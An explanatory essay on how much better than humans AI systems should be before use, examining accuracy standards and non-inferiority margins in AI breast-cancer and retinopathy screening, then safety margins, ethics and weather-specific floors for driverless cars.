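The last possible comparison is with whoever the patient would actually see. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, cite a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028. Where the alternative is a long wait or no examination, a machine worse than the best specialist could still save lives.

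### Who marks the answers

Suppose a panel of experts labels 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. If those labels are the answer key, a perfect machine would score 95%, because its 50 correct disagreements with the panel would count as errors. A machine that copied all of the panel's mistakes would score 100%. A test scored this way therefore cannot show that a machine is more accurate than the panel.

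Breast screening has a less obvious version of the same problem. Doctors find some cancers at screening and others only when a woman develops symptoms before her next appointment, which are called interval cancers. If researchers count only the first group, the human readers have a large advantage, because a cancer enters that group only if human readers sent the woman for further tests. *Population-wide evaluation* makes the effect easy to see. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 examinations in southern Denmark, with follow-up for two years. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that its overall sensitivity matched that of the first reader:

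| Cancers counted | Caught by first readers | Caught by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (1,476) | 1,252 (85%) | 1,166 (79%) |
| Interval cancers (557) | 39 (7%) | 126 (23%) |
| All (2,033) | 1,291 (64%) | 1,292 (64%) |

The AI matches the readers on all cancers but is six points behind on those the programme found. In a starker example from Warren and colleagues, the pair of human readers, before arbitration, caught 100% of the cancers found at screening, almost by definition.

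Biopsy and follow-up can settle whether a reading was correct because neither depends on what a reader thought of the image. A pathologist examines the tissue, or, if none was taken, follow-up shows whether a cancer appears. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services and followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening. Of the 2,001 cancers, only 876 had been found at the original screening. The AI caught 91.3% of those but 54.1% of the full set. A buyer who sees only one of these figures could easily misjudge the system.

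Follow-up counts tumours that nobody could have seen on the day of the scan. It can also wrongly credit a machine for marking a harmless spot in a woman who later develops cancer elsewhere in the breast. Warren and colleagues checked where Google's system had placed its marks. It flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers but marked the right spot in only 16%. For cancers found at the next screening, the figures were 29% and 15%.

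### A test for patients who may see nobody

Doctors don't biopsy the retina to look for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. For this disease, researchers can get around the panel problem by giving the experts better images than the machine has. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) did this for IDx-DR, which became the first AI the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image.

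The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff with four hours' training photographed the participants' eyes for the AI. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and used scans to measure the thickness of the retina. Three expert readers graded the pictures by majority vote. IDx, which makes the AI, paid for the trial, but a separate company locked the software and held the results so that IDx could not access them.

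The bars, which the investigators had discussed with the FDA beforehand, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 people with complete results, the AI caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, so it passed. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The statistical test only had to rule out 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, which it did comfortably. A bar can therefore include both a target that the investigators hope to reach and a lower threshold that they must prove the system exceeds, and a pass is proof only that the system exceeds the lower threshold.

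An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, where the experts worked from the same photographs as the software. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the later drop partly to the experts' better images, partly to less experienced photographers, and partly to the use of patients who had not been specially selected. Retinal scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, but the experts had identified it in the photographs of only 6. The software referred 16 of the 19, although it may have detected other damage in some of them.

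The main argument for the test is that it could find more cases than current care does. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases when measured against the same grading standard. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had the recommended eye examinations. If half of 1,000 people with the eye disease see an ophthalmologist who catches 73% of cases, 365 get a diagnosis. A test that catches 87% of cases at an ordinary doctor's visit could find 870 if everyone took it. This calculation is optimistic, because a diagnosis helps only if the patient then goes to the specialist, and some people who skip eye examinations will skip that appointment too.

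An ophthalmologist also looks for more than one disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the AI did not refer six of them. It was not meant to detect glaucoma, and the sample is small. But the AI was better than the doctor only for the disease being tested, and a patient who took a negative result to mean that both eyes were healthy would be mistaken.

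The test, now sold as LumineticsCore, is widely used. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it and accepts contractual liability for its diagnoses. Evidence that it saves sight is harder to find. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) still gives the 2018 trial's figures for the test's accuracy, and notes that most research on AI in this field measures accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

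### What a non-inferiority margin concedes

Most medical trials of AI try to show that the machine is not much worse than the existing method, rather than that it is better. The non-inferiority margin defines how much worse is acceptable. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference excludes any shortfall larger than the margin. Doctors accept this when the new method offers something else, such as less work for scarce staff. The margin sets how much accuracy they are willing to give up in return, so it deserves scrutiny.

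In Google's NHS study, the margin was five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Kelly and colleagues compared the AI with the first human reader, whom they considered most representative of a typical reader. In four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. The first reader caught 43.7% of the 2,001 cancers and cleared 95.2% of the healthy women.

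A margin of five percentage points in sensitivity is 100 cancers out of 2,001. In specificity, it is about 5,700 healthy women out of 113,972. The first reader had wrongly flagged about 5,500, so the margin would have allowed the AI to double the number of false alarms. In Sweden, where radiologists wrongly recall about 1.5% of women, the same margin would allow false alarms to more than quadruple. Warren and colleagues, who used the same margin in a companion study, suggest that future trials consider separate margins for sensitivity and specificity.

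The AI needed the non-inferiority margin only for specificity. It caught 54.1% of the cancers, about 208 more than the first reader, and was statistically superior on sensitivity. Its specificity was 94.3%, which meant about 1,000 more false alarms. That was correctly classed as non-inferior under the rules of the test, even though false alarms rose by almost a fifth. Whether catching 208 more cancers is worth 1,000 more false alarms depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer found, which the margin does not specify.

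The AI also did better than the second reader and the final decision after arbitration, again with higher sensitivity and a specificity within the margin. For women attending for the first time, both its sensitivity and its specificity were higher. It flagged 7.1% of these women, compared with 8.5% for the arbitrated decision and 11.8% for the first reader, and found at least as many cancers. Radiologists have no earlier images to compare in these cases, so they lose one of their advantages over the AI.

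Two further results weaken the case that the machine can beat a human team. The records mostly dated from 2015 and 2016, and when the researchers ran the system silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, it flagged far too many women: 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The AI still ranked cases as well as before, but newer X-ray machines, a different mix of patients and more selective human readers had made the old threshold wrong. After about two weeks the researchers raised it, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the humans at both services. This met their target of staying within two percentage points of the first reader at the first service, but the gap at the second was 5.3 points. Data drift is itself a kind of bad condition, and the human rates used for comparison had changed too.

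The other result comes from testing the AI as part of a team. Warren and colleagues took 45,602 of the women, replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's, and had 22 NHS readers carry out the arbitration. The final decisions were about as good as those of two human readers, with sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% and specificity of 96.8% against 96.5%. Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI had together flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, twice as many as two human readers. Afterwards the figure was 8.8%, against 5.9% for the human team.

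The arbitrators correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women and wrongly overruled it on 93 women with cancer. In many of those 93 cases, the AI had marked the wrong place or several places at once. Readers also dismissed some of its warnings because of earlier images, which the AI does not use. Still, comparing the AI alone with readers would have led people to expect earlier diagnoses that the team did not deliver.

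### MASAI, a trial of radiologists with AI

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the strongest evidence on AI in screening, because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI and then followed them to find the cancers that screening had missed. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, commercial software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on the images with higher scores. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman.

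Lång and colleagues planned an interim check at 80,000 women, when the trial could be stopped if the AI group's detection rate was 3 cancers per 1,000 women or lower. The normal rate was 5, and they chose 3 as a worst case because a single reader might miss more. Under this rule, the trial could have continued with a detection rate almost 40% below normal. That makes sense as a threshold for an emergency stop during a trial, but it would be a very poor standard for approving a product. The AI group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000, well above the threshold, and the control group's was 5.1.

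The main test was the rate of interval cancers, which tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. The AI method could have up to 20% more of them and still pass. Lång and colleagues explain that they weighed the number of interval cancers against the reading workload, so they accepted a possible increase in exchange for less work for radiologists. At the control group's eventual rate of 1.76 per 1,000, the margin allowed one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened.

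Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 0.88 times the control group's rate. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly passed the limit of 1.20. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the difference at 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

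The Swedish trial showed that any increase in interval cancers with AI is probably under 18%, but it did not show a reduction. Other results were more clearly favourable. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) gives final detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and a 44% cut in reading work.

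Margins can also compound. If a later product were tested against the AI method with another 20% margin, it could in principle pass with 44% more interval cancers than the original double reading (1.2 × 1.2). A regulator can prevent this by always comparing new products with the original method, although clinics may have stopped using it after some years.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save more lives. Some of the extra cancers in the AI group were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some of these would never have harmed the woman. At the interim check there were 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. A biopsy can show that a reader was right to call something cancer, but not that finding it did any good. Sánchez notes that none of MASAI's analyses covered deaths or overdiagnosis.

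MASAI did not test the software alone either, but its interim figures give a rough idea of how the software would have done. The radiologists in the AI group recalled 861 women and found 244 cancers. If the software had recalled the 861 women with the highest scores, it would have found at most 208 of those cancers, because the other 36 were in women with scores below 10. The estimate is unfair to the software in one way, because it leaves out any cancers that the software flagged and the radiologists dismissed. This is the answer-key problem again, and only follow-up of those women could correct it.

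Evidence from elsewhere also favours combining AI with radiologists. In a German study of more than a million mammograms, described by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in their advice for the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI alone was less accurate than unaided radiologists, but AI that left the less certain cases to radiologists was more accurate. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that AI is ready to be a second reader but not to replace the radiologist. Their pooled AUC for AI alone was 0.890, but in a new programme it could plausibly be from 0.731 to 0.960. MASAI involved only one reading centre, one make of X-ray machine and 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, so a clinic with less practised readers can't assume the same result.

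So MASAI supports requiring radiologists who use this software in this way to do about as well as two radiologists without it. It doesn't justify removing the radiologist. The strict rule compares a machine with a person, so it isn't obvious how to apply it to a team, yet for now teams are the most common way of using AI in screening. A regulator who tests only the software may underestimate or overestimate the team. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study known as GEMINI, AI flagged 1,345 extra cases for human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, a gain that depended on their skill in dismissing the other 1,290. In a trial that Sánchez describes, the team did worse than the software alone. Doctors working through written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4, an early OpenAI language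 model, and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

Working with AI may also change how well doctors perform without it. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% after. This was a single before-and-after study, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. If the software did cause it, regulators should measure human readers before clinics adopt a system, because a standard based on readers who have come to rely on it would be too low.

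## How much safer than people a system should be

The design of the Swedish screening trial allowed for a somewhat worse result in return for less work. Most proposals for driverless cars instead require them to be safer than human drivers, by anywhere from 10% to a hundredfold. Campaigners and engineers often speak of cars that are "ten times safer", which means 90% fewer deaths or crashes per mile. Twice as safe means 50% fewer, and four times as safe means 75% fewer.

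A low safety requirement brings self-driving cars into use sooner, while a high one keeps people driving until the cars are better, and either can lead to deaths.

### The argument for starting early

The argument for a small margin has four premises:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people. More than 37,000 died on US roads in 2016.
2. A car that is slightly safer than the average driver starts preventing deaths as soon as people use it.
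3. Self-driving software improves with experience, so cars in wide use will improve faster than a small test fleet.
4. Only the total number of deaths matters, whoever the victims are and however they die.

Advocates rarely state the last premise. If all four are true, regulators should admit the cars as soon as they beat the average driver.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy research organisation, tested the argument with a simulation in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy that allows the sale of self-driving cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. The model estimates road deaths year by year, with and without the cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the assumptions that the user supplies, including how much people will drive, how quickly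 ordinary cars become safer, when the new cars arrive and how fast they spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether cars already on the road can receive upgrades.

Kalra and Groves compared introducing autonomous vehicles early with waiting, across 500 possible futures. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, early introduction could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Waiting did not save lives in the long run in any of the futures. At best the death tolls were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

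RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the futures in detail:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

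This gap comes more from the slow replacement of cars than from faster learning. People take decades to replace their cars, and the early scenario starts that process 20 years sooner, while its cars become nearly perfect only about five years before the late ones. A taxi company can add vehicles faster than private owners replace theirs, so a late start would probably cause fewer additional deaths if most driverless cars were taxis.

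The model also cannot show that learning depends on wide use, because the user has to assume how fast the cars improve. Each of the 500 futures is a set of assumptions, so their agreement is only as reliable as the range of assumptions that Kalra and Groves chose. They recognized that waiting would be harmless if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but they thought this implausible.

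At least one company has since come close to it. Changing Lanes reports that over more than 220 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Americans drive trillions of miles a year, so Waymo reached that level in less than a ten-thousandth of one year's traffic. This weakens the third premise, but it doesn't support keeping the cars off the road until they are nearly perfect, because Waymo gained its experience on public streets.

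Kalra herself did not recommend the lowest bar. She told RAND that the right answer probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because public anger after one crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all. (RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company, and said that he had no influence on the research.)

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had considered an even lower standard, since cars worse than the average driver might save more lives in the end if early use made them improve quickly. Koopman and Widen object that this puts people on the road today in extra danger to benefit people later, when nobody knows how soon the benefit will come, or whether it will. They point to a test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, well before one would expect a death at the rate for human drivers.

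### When early use costs lives

Using a system early can also delay a better one, for example if a crash turns the public against the technology. Suppose that 40,000 people a year die on the roads and that driverless cars take over a tenth of the driving, which would otherwise account for 4,000 of the deaths. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers save 400 lives a year, and cars that are ten times safer save 3,600. If the better cars are five years away, using the mediocre ones in the meantime saves 2,000 lives. But each year of delay to the better cars means 3,200 more deaths, the difference between 3,600 and 400, so a delay of seven and a half months cancels the whole gain. If the public reaction also takes the mediocre cars off the road, a delay of less than seven months is enough.

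More generally, let *a* be the share of deaths that the early system prevents, *b* the share that the better one prevents, and *T* the number of years of early use. Early use breaks even if it postpones the better system by

*aT* ÷ (*b* − *a*) years

The number of deaths and the share of driving cancel out, so the result is the same for a small fleet and a large one. For five years of early use before a system that is ten times safer, the formula gives:

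| Safety of the early cars | Lives saved per year | Postponement that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% safer | 400 | 7.5 months |
| Twice as safe | 2,000 | 6 years 3 months |
| Four times as safe | 3,000 | 25 years |

So the case for early use is fragile if the cars are 10% safer than people and very strong if they are four times safer. The same arithmetic counts against waiting for cars that are a hundred times safer. They would save 3,960 lives a year, only 360 more than cars that are ten times safer. Five years' use of the ten-times-safer cars would therefore make up for getting the hundred-times-safer ones 50 years later.

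If early use speeds up the better cars instead, as RAND's argument assumes, each year gained saves another 3,200 lives. Early use can therefore matter more for its effect on when the better cars arrive than for the 2,000 lives it saves directly. There is little evidence on public reaction, but one crash can stop a company without stopping the industry. After a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise suspended its operations, while its rival Waymo kept driving.

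### Why 10% safer may not be safer

The calculation assumes that the cars replace average drivers. In the earlier invented example, the average crash rate was 1.4 times the attentive driver's. If the cars replaced only attentive drivers, and deaths were proportional to crash rates, about 2,860 people a year would have died on that tenth of the driving without the cars, rather than 4,000. The cars would therefore have to be about 29% safer than average to match the drivers they replaced. Cars that were 10% safer than average would kill 3,600 people a year, about 740 more than those drivers. Cars that were ten times safer than average would kill 400, saving about 2,460 lives.

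A 10% gain may also come from the vehicle rather than the computer driver. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10% fewer deaths only because every car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same cars would be even safer with human drivers, a situation Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. As evidence that this can happen, they cite an analysis which estimated that crashes were 11% more frequent with one partial-automation feature on than off, although the cars still did much better than the US fleet as a whole.

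More travel can also cancel a small safety gain. If cheap rides lead people to travel 11% more in cars that are 10% safer per mile, about as many people die as before. Koopman therefore argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that regulators should look at deaths per head of population as well as per mile. One reader replied that the extra trips benefit the people who take them, which is a fair point about mobility but doesn't affect the number of lives saved.

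Human drivers also tend to fail one at a time, while thousands of cars running the same software can fail together. Koopman and Widen's examples include a defective update, a power cut that disables traffic lights and an overloaded mobile network. Suppose a bad update multiplies a fleet's death rate by ten. If the cars are normally 10% safer than people, four and a half days of the fault would cancel a year's saving in lives. If they are ten times safer, the fault would have to last a year to do the same, because it would only raise their death rate to the human level. A company can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few cars first, but that doesn't protect against a power cut.

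### Harm that shifts to other people

The fourth premise of the delay argument is ethical, so simulation cannot settle it. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Unlike the occupants, the pedestrians neither chose the car nor get a ride from it. According to Koopman and Widen, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report for the European Commission, recommends that no category of road user should face a greater risk, even if total harm falls.

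A defender of early use can reply that banning this car kills 1,000 people to save 100, and that the 1,000 are just as real. The best answer to this serious objection draws on a comparison with vaccination in the report of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). A vaccine may harm a few people, but before anyone knows who they are, everyone has reason to want it because it lowers everyone's risk. The commission was discussing how to program cars for unavoidable crashes, and thought a rule that minimised casualties could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. The same reasoning applies to whether a car should be allowed on the road. Everyone has reason in advance to accept a car that makes everyone safer, but a pedestrian has no such reason to accept one that makes only its passengers safer.

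Koopman uses two extreme hypothetical examples to show that reducing total deaths is not enough. In one, US road deaths drop from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. In the other, robotaxi passengers never die, but the risk to pedestrians triples. US pedestrian deaths would rise from 7,522, the 2022 figure, to about 22,600 a year, but total road deaths would still fall by more than 40%.

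Neither example could happen with a tenfold margin. If total deaths fell to 4,000, pedestrian deaths would drop by nearly half even if every victim were a pedestrian. A tenfold margin therefore reduces deaths in any group that already suffers more than a tenth of them. Deaths could still rise in smaller groups, such as road workers, wheelchair users or children outside schools, so these groups need a rule of their own.

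### Positive risk balance

The German commission, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, called for a positive risk balance, meaning that a system must cause less harm than human driving. Once a system meets that requirement, risks that technology cannot remove are no reason to bar its introduction. The commission did not say how much less harm the system must cause or which human driver it should be compared with. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes a later white paper in which the industry did name a reference driver, promising fewer crashes on average than an average human driver, and finds that the white paper's definitions give developers too large a say in what counts as acceptable risk.

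Both sides of the dispute can cite the commission. It said society may have an ethical duty to introduce automated driving if this prevents harm, which supports the argument from delay. But it also put protecting individuals above all utilitarian considerations and said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Its rule clearly excludes cars that are worse than human drivers, even if early use would improve them.

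Koopman and Widen consider positive risk balance necessary but insufficient, and add further criteria:

- Vulnerable and disadvantaged groups must not bear more risk than before.
- The computer driver must almost never do what would be negligent in a person, and must drive defensively.
- Manufacturers must follow the industry's own safety standards.
- They must reduce each specific danger as far as is reasonable, whatever the overall total.
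- They must address ethical questions such as openness and accountability, and must not leave test drivers or owners to take the blame for a faulty product.

The negligence criterion follows from how courts work. A person who has saved a thousand lives is still held responsible for killing someone by running a red light, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to excuse a computer driver because its average safety record is good.

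In his later essay, Koopman treats such criteria as separate thresholds, so a good result on one cannot make up for failure on another. Once a car is no worse than comparable human-driven cars on total harm, he sees no reason to hold it back for further improvement on that measure. This approach avoids having to decide how many passengers' lives are worth one pedestrian's, but a car that halved deaths could still wait for years because of one unmet criterion. That delay would be hard to defend if the criterion were Koopman's requirement that driverless cars should not draw passengers away from safer public transport, which depends on city planners at least as much as on the manufacturer. It would be easier to defend if the cars ran red lights, because a competent company should be able to make its cars obey them.

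### Factors of 10 and 100

Koopman gave reasons for a much larger margin in an earlier book, excerpted on his blog, Safe Autonomy. Engineers routinely build in a safety factor, often about 2 for a well-understood structure. For driverless cars he argues for about 10, because nobody can accurately predict a new car's death rate before wide use and because death rates with human drivers vary so much with road, vehicle and driver. At a factor of 10, he says, differences between driver ages or neighbourhoods, for example, become small by comparison.

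He also argues that, while the technology is immature, the design team should aim for a car it expects to be a hundred times safer, though the manufacturer would not have to prove that improvement. Optimistic predictions and unusually dangerous conditions might easily use up a factor of ten. The remaining factor of ten would cover public expectations and the bad luck of an early fatal crash.

Some of Koopman's reasons, such as damage to the brand and the risk that a court will treat one crash as a defect in the whole fleet, apply to a manufacturer rather than a regulator. They are good reasons for a company to aim high, but they don't show that the law should forbid a car that is five times safer than people. Uncertainty is a better reason for a legal margin, but it shrinks as the miles accumulate, so the required margin should shrink too. Koopman and Widen concede that a tenfold or greater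 margin simplifies the comparison with human drivers by asking for more safety than a positive risk balance may strictly need.

### The Gain & Guard Rule

The most detailed proposal is the rule that Families for Safe Streets published in June 2026. Its Gain half requires a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes, averaged over all the operating domains where regulators let the cars drive and weighted by how much they drive in each. Its Guard half forbids the cars from having higher rates than human drivers in any single domain.

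Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, defends the number in Streetsblog by comparing road travel with commercial aviation, which is up to 1,000 times safer per passenger-mile. He attributes the difference to regulation and wants the minimum to rise over time towards a hundred times safer than human driving. The comparison shows that societies can achieve very low death rates when they insist on them, but not that automated cars should have to be ten times safer before they replace human drivers, who are more dangerous than pilots.

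The rule answers the argument from delay by admitting cars in five stages, from simulation to full deployment, with regulators deciding when a company may advance. Changing Lanes reports example thresholds of twice and four times as safe for supervised pilot projects. Those figures fit the arithmetic, since early use at either level could be worthwhile even if it led to a postponement of years. But the size of the pilots matters as much as the threshold. In the example, a car that was four times safer would save 3,000 lives a year if it did 10% of the nation's driving, but only 300 if regulators held it to 1%. Holding it there until it was ten times safer would mean 2,700 more deaths a year, and the regulator would need a good reason to accept them.

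Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the proposal and endorses it, argues that the rule is achievable because Waymo already meets the tenfold floor. The figures only partly support this. A 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes is nearly seventeenfold, but an 82% reduction in all injury crashes is about 5.6-fold, and the rule covers injuries in general. The newsletter is more persuasive when it says that a useful bar is one that some systems clear and others do not. The staged entry also partly answers the complaint that a floor only one company can reach would protect that company from competition, because rivals could keep operating at the lower thresholds while they improve.

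The Guard test matters most in domains that account for less than a tenth of the harm human drivers would cause. In a larger domain, a car that was worse than people would already fail the Gain test, which requires total harm to fall to a tenth of the human level. Suppose that streets around schools account for 3% of the harm human drivers would cause. A car that was 50% more dangerous than people there and twenty times safer everywhere else would cause about 9.4% of the human total (0.97 × 0.05 plus 0.03 × 1.5), so it would pass the Gain test but fail the Guard test.

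Failing the Guard test need not lead to many deaths, because the regulator could withdraw permission for the streets around schools and leave the car in use elsewhere. A greater weakness is that the test covers places and conditions, not categories of people. A car could be safer than human drivers on city streets overall but more dangerous to wheelchair users there. The proposal partly addresses this with a separate certification requirement that cars detect people equally well regardless of skin tone, age, body type or mobility device.

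### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that the public would reject a 10% improvement. Koopman and Widen cite Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that a broadly acceptable goal would be a hundred times as safe. Engineers have started to base safety requirements on such answers. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* starts from a survey whose respondents expect driverless cars to be four to five times safer.

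*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) describes a later experiment by Liu and colleagues in which matching the safety of human drivers was far from enough for people to accept an AI driver. It also cites Nees's finding that most people rate their own driving as above average, and concludes that this is why the promise of a car safer than the average driver does not persuade them. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) consider illusory superiority (people's tendency to think themselves better than others) and algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on a machine's decisions) as possible causes of what they call extreme safety demands.

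Most people can be better than average in this case, as the attentive people who drive 90% of the miles are in the invented example. It is sensible for a careful driver to turn down a car that is 10% safer than average, but not for a careless driver who believes he is careful. Researchers cannot distinguish between the two with a survey that asks people to rate their own driving.

Surveys may be a poor guide to what people will accept. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is close to the "tolerable" figure and nowhere near a hundredfold, yet enough people ride its taxis to keep them running in several cities. Those passengers chose to ride, so their choice doesn't show that other people on the street accept the risk. However, *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* also cites Hulse and colleagues, who found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless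 cars more favourably than regular drivers did, perhaps because human drivers already put them in danger. Road tests by Liu and colleagues found that acceptance depends on passengers' feelings during a ride as well as their judgement of how well the car performs.

Koopman thinks that individual incidents, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine or passing a stopped school bus, shape public opinion more than the overall crash rate does. If he is right, a company can't gain public tolerance just by being much safer than human drivers.

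Surveys are more useful to a regulator for anticipating public anger than for deciding how safe a car ought to be. A company that launches a car 10% safer than average has to be confident that the public reaction won't set the technology back by more than seven and a half months, and the surveys give little reason for that confidence.

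## Setting the bar for bad conditions

A car can have far fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous than they are in a storm. The Guard half of the Gain & Guard Rule exists to catch such a car. An invented example shows how an average can hide one. Suppose that 95% of miles are in clear weather and 5% are in storms, and that people and a driverless system have these crash rates per million miles:

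| | Clear weather | Storms | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 12 | 4.4 |
| System | 1 | 20 | 1.95 |

The last column weights each rate by its share of the miles, so the system's figure is (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 20) = 1.95. The system's overall crash rate is 56% lower than people's, but its rate in storms is 67% higher. Just over half of its crashes happen in storms, which make up 5% of its miles.

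A system with the same clear-weather record could be much worse than this one in storms and still beat the human average. It could crash 69 times per million storm miles, nearly six times the human rate, before its overall rate reached the human average of 4.4. The comparison also depends on where the company operates. If storms made up more than about 27% of the miles, the current system would crash more often than people overall, and the company could reverse that by sending more of its cars to dry cities.

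If people drive in storms and the system drives the rest of the time, the total falls to 1.55 (0.95 × 1 plus 0.05 × 12). This is lower than either could achieve alone, because each drives only in the weather it handles better.

### Four possible requirements

A regulator who worries about bad conditions could write at least four different rules. A best-average requirement selects the option with the fewest crashes over all miles. A floor in every condition requires the system to be no worse than the reference human in each one, so good results in clear weather cannot make up for bad results in storms. The Guard test is a floor of this kind. A best-worst-case requirement selects the option with the lowest crash rate in its own worst condition. An operating-domain ban bars the system from any condition where it has not met the floor and leaves those miles to people.

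These rules can lead to different choices. Imagine a second, more cautious system, with 3.5 crashes per million miles in clear weather and 11 in storms:

| Option | Clear weather | Storms | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People everywhere | 4 | 12 | 4.40 |
| Original system everywhere | 1 | 20 | 1.95 |
| Cautious system everywhere | 3.5 | 11 | 3.88 |
| Original system, with people in storms | 1 | 12 | 1.55 |

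If one system has to drive everywhere, the original system has the best average. The floor rules it out and admits the cautious one. The best-worst-case requirement selects the cautious system even over the combination in the last row, because its worst-case figure is 11 and the combination's is 12. Over a billion miles, choosing the cautious system over the combination would prevent 50 crashes in storms and add 2,375 in clear weather. The ban produces the combination, which has the fewest crashes in the table.

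The strict rule's second premise, that the hardest conditions decide, is therefore a bad guide if it means choosing a system by its worst case alone. It is much easier to defend if it means that a system may drive in a condition once it has met the minimum standard for that condition.

Even a floor does little to reduce total crashes when the condition is rare. If storms made up one mile in a thousand, letting the original system drive through them would add only 0.008 crashes per million miles, an increase of less than 1%. Changing drivers at the edge of every storm could easily cause more crashes than that. The better reason to keep a floor for rare conditions is that the extra risk may fall on a few people. Road workers on a closed lane, for example, gain nothing from the ride and could bear nearly all of the danger.

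### Which people drive in a storm

The human rate of 12 comes from people who drove during storms, and they are not a representative sample of drivers. Many careful people put off the trip. Those who still go may include ambulance crews and lorry drivers with years of practice, as well as people who haven't realised how bad the road is. The rate could therefore be higher or lower than an ordinary careful driver's in the same conditions.

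In storms, as in clear weather, a system could beat the human average and still be more dangerous than careful drivers. The problem is harder to correct in storms because the mix of drivers changes from one storm to the next.

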